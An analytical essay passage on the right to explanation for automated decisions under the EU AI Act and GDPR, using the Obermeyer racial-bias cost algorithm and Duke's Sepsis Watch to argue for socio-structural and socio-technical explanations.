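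Article 86 differs in two ways from the GDPR right that CK relied on. The GDPR right is aimed at decisions based solely on automated processing, whereas Article 86 doesn't exclude cases in which an employee considers a score and then decides. Article 86 also places the duty to explain on the organisation that uses the system, which in CK's case would be the phone operator. But it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European Consumer Organisation, concludes that Article 86 won't apply where the GDPR's right to explanation does. Article 86 is therefore mainly useful for people whom the GDPR right doesn't cover.

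BEUC wants these explanations to help people recognise when an organisation has broken the law. For example, they should let people discover that nobody had effectively supervised the system or that its data were biased, and complain to the authorities. BEUC argues that the CJEU's reasoning in CK's case supports this, because the judges decided what an explanation must contain by considering what people need it for. But the wording of Article 86 is narrower, and an organisation could describe the system's role and the main elements of a decision without mentioning either problem. BEUC has asked for official guidelines, and for new legislation if those are not enough.

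On a straightforward reading, the right in Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, as has most of the AI Act, but the date is hard to establish because an amendment postponed parts of the Act. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which took effect a week before that date, postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the amended timetable, which Holistic AI's *Article 113* reproduces, doesn't list it among the postponed provisions.

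But the right depends on the system being high-risk, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes that the postponed sections include the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. An organisation could argue that until those rules apply, it has no high-risk system to explain. It could also cite an exemption in the amended Act. Organisations operating high-risk systems already in use before the postponed rules begin are exempt unless the design changes significantly from that date onwards. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.) If this exemption covers Article 86, as its general wording suggests, people may be unable to use the right before 2 December 2027. A private credit agency that launches its system before then and does not significantly change its design could remain exempt for years afterwards. The GDPR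 contains no such delay, so a customer in CK's position can demand an explanation now.

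## Two hospital systems explained by the institutions around them

A customer who learns exactly how a company scored her may still not know why people in her position tend to score badly. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, published by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues in October 2019, gives an example from US health care. It examined a commercial algorithm that helped choose patients for extra care. The algorithm did what its developers had built it to do, but Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to get the same score.

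### A score that predicted cost

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use algorithms to decide who would benefit most. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million Americans a year.

The algorithm took a year of a patient's insurance claims, which included diagnoses, medications, costs, age and sex, but not race. It used these to predict the patient's total medical costs for the following year. At the hospital in the study, patients with scores in the top 3% qualified for the programme automatically. Other patients above the 55th percentile were considered by their own doctors, who judged whether the programme would help.

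Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients with their medical records. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the white patients' average of 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure and blood sugar at equal scores, so the difference is unlikely to be just a result of doctors recording more diagnoses for them.

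Whether the algorithm was biased depends on the outcome one checks. For an outcome Y, it treats the two groups alike if patients with the same score R have the same Y on average:

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, white]

This was roughly true if Y is the next year's costs, but false if Y is illness. In the top 5% of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. The results for cost and illness differ because Black patients' care cost $1,801 a year less than that of white patients with the same number of chronic conditions.

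A more accurate algorithm would have had the same problem. Suppose, to simplify, that each condition costs $2,000 a year to treat in white patients, and that Black patients with the same illnesses cost $1,800 less in total. A white patient with four conditions then costs $8,000, and Black patients who cost the same have 4.9 conditions on average. An algorithm that predicted costs perfectly would give all these patients the same score.

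Obermeyer and colleagues estimated in two ways how correcting this would change who qualifies. In a simulation, they replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. But the simulation used information on how ill patients turned out to be, which no algorithm has in advance. For a more realistic estimate, the researchers trained three algorithms that differed only in what they predicted. These are the results for the 3% of patients with the highest scores:

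| Target of the prediction | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Costs of emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the Black share of the group.

Doctors made the final decision on many of the places but did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference that could easily be chance. Picking those with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9%.

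### Where an account of the model ends

If someone reverse-engineered this algorithm as completely as Nanda and colleagues did their addition network, the account would cover every input and step and conclude that the algorithm predicts cost. The account would be faithful and would reveal no error to fix, because the developers had asked for a prediction of cost. But nobody could learn from it that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, because that depends on how the score relates to patients' health. The researchers found this only by linking the scores to blood tests and medical records.

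The account would also not explain why the developers chose to predict cost. Insurance claims record costs precisely, while health has no single measure, and saving money was one of the programme's aims. The choice was also conventional. The Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost.

It is harder to explain why equally ill people cost different amounts. Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of insurance can't be the reason. Obermeyer and colleagues cite other research suggesting that poorer patients struggle to reach a clinic or get time off work, that some doctors treat Black patients differently, and that many Black patients trust medicine less. In one randomised trial, Black patients took up more preventive care when their doctor was Black. Obermeyer and colleagues did not test how much each of these reasons contributed.

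In *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford had already objected in general to equating transparency with seeing inside a system. They argue that people can look at a system's workings without understanding them, and can understand them without having any power to change them. They recommend looking across a system, at the people, institutions and machines that together produce its results. In the cost case, an inspector with the full code but no health records would have missed the bias.

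In *Beyond Model Interpretability*, Smart and Kasirzadeh (2024) propose the term "socio-structural explanation" for one that accounts for a system's outputs by the social structures that shaped them, such as institutional rules, habits, the distribution of resources, and physical things like roads and buildings. They explain the cost algorithm by its developers' use of cost as a measure of need in a health system where Black patients had long had worse access to care, so that lower spending looked like better health.

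They introduce the idea with an example from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel. A teacher decides in advance to give one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs. Mary writes an original and thoughtful final exam and gets the A. With only one A available, she got it because her exam was the *best*. That it was original and thoughtful doesn't explain the grade by itself, because if the whole class had written original and thoughtful exams, 49 students would still have gone without an A.

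The care programme works in a similar way, because only 3% of patients can qualify automatically. Suppose that a Black patient just misses the cut-off because she couldn't leave work to see a specialist, which kept her costs low. This causal story about one patient may be entirely correct. If she had got the time off, she might have qualified, but someone else would have dropped below the cut-off, and Black patients as a group would still have had to be sicker than white patients to qualify. The socio-structural explanation is about why people in her position tend to have low costs for their level of illness, even though the details differ from one patient to the next.

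Smart and Kasirzadeh draw a related distinction from the philosopher Sally Haslanger, who considers why women remain economically worse off than men. One can point to women's choices, such as putting children before a career, or to the institutions and norms that limit what they can choose. Similarly, one could say that a patient "chose" not to see a specialist, or ask what she would have had to give up to go.

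This explanation is meant to explain a pattern across thousands of patients to anyone who can change the target or patients' access to care. It is right if the conditions it names lower spending on Black patients relative to their illness, so that removing those conditions would reduce the difference in spending.

### An alarm that gave no reasons

Sepsis Watch, the sepsis tool that Nyrup and Robinson discuss, went live in the emergency department of Duke University Hospital in North Carolina on 5 November 2018. The people around it shaped what happened after it produced an output, whereas social conditions shaped the cost algorithm's target before any hospital used it. In *The Human Body is a Black Box*, Sendak, Futoma and colleagues (2019) describe how they built Sepsis Watch as a "socio-technical system" and made no deliberate effort to explain its outputs.

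A deep learning model estimates each patient's risk of sepsis every hour from their medical history, vital signs and test results. If the risk is above 60%, the patient appears in red on a tablet carried by a nurse from the hospital's rapid response team. The nurse phones the patient's emergency doctor, who decides whether to treat. If the doctor decides to treat, the nurse uses the tablet to check that staff complete each step on time.

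Only about one in five patients above the 60% threshold had sepsis. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) reports that about seven patients a day were rated high risk, so five or six of those alarms were probably false. An earlier system, which showed pop-up warnings in patients' records, had already failed because of false alarms. It produced more than 100 warnings a day for some patients, and staff cancelled 86% of them.

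The developers gave several reasons for not explaining the alarms. Doctors already use laboratory tests without knowing exactly how they work. Experts disagree about how to define sepsis, and its causes are poorly understood, so it is unclear what a good explanation would contain. The developers also noted that treatment doesn't depend on the cause. But doctors still have to decide whether the patient has sepsis, and knowing the reason for an alarm might help them when most alarms are false.

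### What earned the staff's trust

The developers relied on the hospital's own staff and procedures instead of explanations. The project began with a problem that doctors at the hospital had identified, and the team trained the model on data from the hospital's patients. Clinicians reviewed the data and helped set the threshold. For three months before launch, the model ran on live data while only a few clinicians could see its output.

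The team also learned that managers wanted statistics, while doctors and nurses cared more about individual patients, so the team presented cases that the model had detected early and cases where it had failed. It wrote a one-page "Model Facts" sheet, similar to a medicine label, to warn staff not to use the model in intensive care without further evaluation and to make clear that the model gave no rationale for high scores. The team registered a trial in advance, recruited an outside board to monitor safety, and discussed switching the system off if care did not improve.

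Sendak and colleagues estimate that staff spent about 8,000 hours on the project, not counting students and trainees. In the month before the launch, the team spent nearly a dozen hours a week building relationships between groups such as the rapid response nurses and the emergency doctors, who had previously had little contact.

Some of these measures gave staff good reason to trust the system, but others may only have made them more comfortable with it. For example, the team always called Sepsis Watch a "tool" and never used the term "artificial intelligence" in its presentations. The developers suspect that staff trusted the model too much at first, before adjusting.

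### How nurses made the alarms usable

*AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*, a press article, reports that doctors still asked why the system had flagged a patient, and that Dina Sarro, one of the nurses, had no good answer. Although nobody had planned it, the nurses started to read a patient's chart before phoning, so that they could describe the patient's condition and answer questions. One person in the developers' study called this "due diligence".

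The doctors had asked what led to the alarm, but the nurses gave them reasons that could justify treatment. A fever and falling blood pressure might justify it whether or not they had raised the model's score. This is risky because someone who searches a sick patient's chart for signs of sepsis may find some even when the alarm is false. But the doctors could at least check those signs, unlike the model's score.

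In *Repairing Innovation*, a field study published by the research institute Data & Society, Elish and Watkins call this kind of work repair. Sepsis Watch disrupted the hospital's hierarchy by having nurses phone doctors, unasked, about the doctors' own patients. The nurses had to pass on the risk scores without seeming to tell the doctors what to do. Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair*, an account of a talk with Sarro and a Duke manager, adds that the nurses drew on what they knew about the emergency team's schedules. Elish and Watkins argue that such work often goes unseen and undervalued, while the people who design a system get the credit.

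The developers' account and the field study mostly agree, but they are not independent, since Elish co-wrote both. According to Royer's (2020) summary of the field study, *Repairing Innovation*, physicians had complaints about the system, while managers believed care had improved.

These observations explain how the alarms came to affect treatment, which no account of the model could do. The explanation would be wrong if patients did equally well when nurses passed on the alarms without reading the charts or choosing a good time. Observations and interviews alone can't settle this, but researchers could test it by comparing shifts or hospitals.

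### Whether patients did better

Duke's publicised results concern how often staff completed the recommended treatment on time. Health Data Management's *Duke leverages AI to identify patients with early stage sepsis* reported a preliminary rise from 28% before the launch to 63% afterwards. Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *2018 Impact Report* similarly says that completion of the three-hour steps doubled. But Sendak and colleagues report that 50.9% of patients received antibiotics and two tests within three hours at baseline. The studies apparently used different measures, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

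These figures don't show whether fewer patients died. The team's registered trial was due to examine deaths as a secondary outcome. MedPath's *Implementation and Evaluations of Sepsis Watch* lists the trial as completed, with 32,003 patients in a single group. Without a control group, a fall in deaths would be hard to attribute to the system.

Attributing an improvement to the model would be even harder. Duke's doctors believed that most failures came from incomplete follow-up rather than missed diagnoses. When Duke introduced Sepsis Watch, nurses also received training on sepsis, began phoning doctors, and got a tool that tracked each step of the treatment. These changes might have improved care even with a much simpler alarm.

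A University of California San Diego study of a different sepsis model, *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, found lower mortality after the hospital introduced alarms that went to nurses. The nurses passed about 55% of the alarms on to doctors, and those patients were more likely to get antibiotics on time, which the researchers suggest is one reason mortality fell. Because the study is a before-and-after comparison, it can't rule out other causes.

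Duke has also shared its model. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested the model's predictions in the emergency departments of another health system, Summa Health. Such a test is useful, but on the socio-technical view it covers only part of what made the system work at Duke. The system also depended on trust between nurses and doctors, which takes another hospital far longer to build than the model takes to install.

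### Showing who used the advice before

Duke's staff learned about the model partly by hearing how it had done on earlier patients. Upol Ehsan and colleagues have proposed building this kind of information into AI systems, an idea that grew out of dissatisfaction with explanations aimed at a single user. *Human-centered Explainable AI* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2020) describes an AI that played the video game *Frogger* while a second system generated reasons for its moves in plain English. One version of the second system used only the part of the screen that the player AI could see, and another used the whole screen. People tended to prefer the whole-screen version's more detailed reasons, although these could mention things that had played no part in the AI's choice. Ehsan and Riedl also argue that researchers who ask "explainable to whom?" should consider the person's social setting, since people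 rarely use AI systems alone.

In *Expanding Explainability* (2021), Ehsan, Riedl and three colleagues developed this into what they call social transparency. A socially transparent system shows, alongside its advice, who received similar advice before, what they did with it, when, and why. The researchers interviewed 29 people who used or worked on AI systems, and showed them a mock-up of a tool that recommends prices to salespeople and displays their coworkers' earlier decisions and comments. A coworker might explain in a comment that they had ignored the recommended price to keep a valued customer, a factor the model did not include.

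The interviewees thought this information would help them judge when to trust the advice and whom to ask about it. They also worried about privacy, copying their colleagues' biases, having too much to read, and whether busy people would write comments. The study shows what people expected from social transparency, but not whether they would make better decisions with it.

Sepsis Watch shows why that needs testing. If a doctor could see what had happened after the last ten high-risk alarms, she would find that about eight were false. She might then sensibly examine the patient before ordering treatment, or she might dismiss the alarm because her colleagues had dismissed most of the others. A record of past decisions could also make a mistake look like good practice. In the cost case, doctors who saw which patients their colleagues had enrolled would mostly have seen choices that followed the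 biased scores.

### How far back to go

Explanations of this kind can grow without limit. Someone who explains the cost algorithm by unequal access to care can then explain the unequal access by poverty, poverty by the job market and housing, and those by centuries of history. Each step may be true, but at some point the explanation is no longer about the algorithm.

The main reply is that the question being asked determines how far the explanation must go. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "why did the system deny me credit" from "why am I not credit-worthy". The first can be answered from the system alone. In the cost case, a patient's predicted costs are enough to explain why she scored below the cut-off. Explaining why Black patients are sicker than white patients with the same scores also requires the fact that their care costs less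 for the same illnesses. Only the further question of why it costs less requires studying the health system.

This reply is clearer about where an explanation should start than about where it should stop, since one can trace the difference in costs back indefinitely. But mechanistic explanations have the same problem, because a network's weights come from its training, which depends on its data, which has causes of its own. In both cases it makes sense to stop at causes the audience can act on. A developer choosing a new target only needs to know that cost understates Black patients' illness, while a health official who wants to equalise access needs to know why it does.

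### Whether anything could refute it

Another worry is that "structural inequality" can explain any result, so the study's results don't test it. Lower costs for Black patients can be attributed to not getting care, and higher costs to getting care too late and ending up in the emergency room. Both patterns appear in the study, where Black patients cost less than equally ill white patients but more on average, because they were sicker.

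More specific claims can be shown to be wrong. If distance from clinics explains the difference in costs, the difference should shrink among patients who live near a clinic. If distrust of doctors explains it, a change of doctor should matter, as it did in the randomised trial. These tests are often slower and less conclusive than switching off a neuron in a model, because researchers can't rerun a health system with one part removed.

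Smart and Kasirzadeh's example of an imaginary hiring model includes one claim that can be tested and one that is too loose to test. The model deducts 0.1 points for each year of a long career gap. In the example, 40% of women have gaps, averaging 2.5 years, while 10% of men have gaps, averaging one year. The average penalty is 0.4 × 2.5 × 0.1 = 0.10 points for women and 0.01 for men. An auditor could remove the penalty and check whether the difference between their average scores shrinks by 0.09 points. Smart and Kasirzadeh also say that the model disadvantages women because it ignores location, which limits the jobs that many mothers can take. But a model that ignores location can't deduct points for it. Location could explain the scores only if it affected something the model does use, such as years of experience, and Smart and Kasirzadeh would need to show that it does.

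### Whether it excuses the model

A company could also use a social explanation as an excuse, arguing that its algorithm is biased because society is unequal and that its developers therefore have nothing to fix. In this case, the developers could reduce the bias substantially without any reform of the health system. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that, at equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. When it worked with the researchers to replace the cost target with one that combined cost and health, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. The choice of inputs also deserves scrutiny, and *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines it in the same case.

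Smart and Kasirzadeh allow explanations to draw on both the model and society. For the hiring model, they suggest changing the scoring and the training data and requiring a person to review certain rejections. They accept that socio-structural explanations are not always useful. The cost case supports combining the two approaches, because the remedy came from knowing both what the algorithm predicted and how that prediction related to race and illness.

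At Duke, the same risk takes another form. If nurses become very good at filtering out false alarms, the hospital may have less reason to improve a model that produces so many. Praise for their work could then help keep a poor tool in use. *AI enters the exam room*, a 2026 article in Scientific American, warns that nurses still carry the risk when alerts misfire or come without an explanation.

### What one patient can do with it

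A socio-structural explanation gives an individual little to act on. A patient who learns that she missed out on extra care because of unequal access to medicine can't change that before her next appointment. If the algorithm predicted her costs correctly, she also has no single mistake to challenge, unlike a customer who has a right to be told the reasons for a decision.

But an explanation of her own score might not help her much either. A faithful counterfactual could show that she would have qualified if her care had cost $5,000 more last year. This would be absurd advice, since the programme exists partly to reduce such costs, but it might lead her to ask why a programme for sick people selects those whose care is expensive. To show that selecting by cost affects Black patients in particular, she would need other patients' records, which a researcher or regulator can get more easily.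 Her best use of the explanation may be to take it to her doctor, who can recommend her for the programme even if her score is too low for automatic selection.
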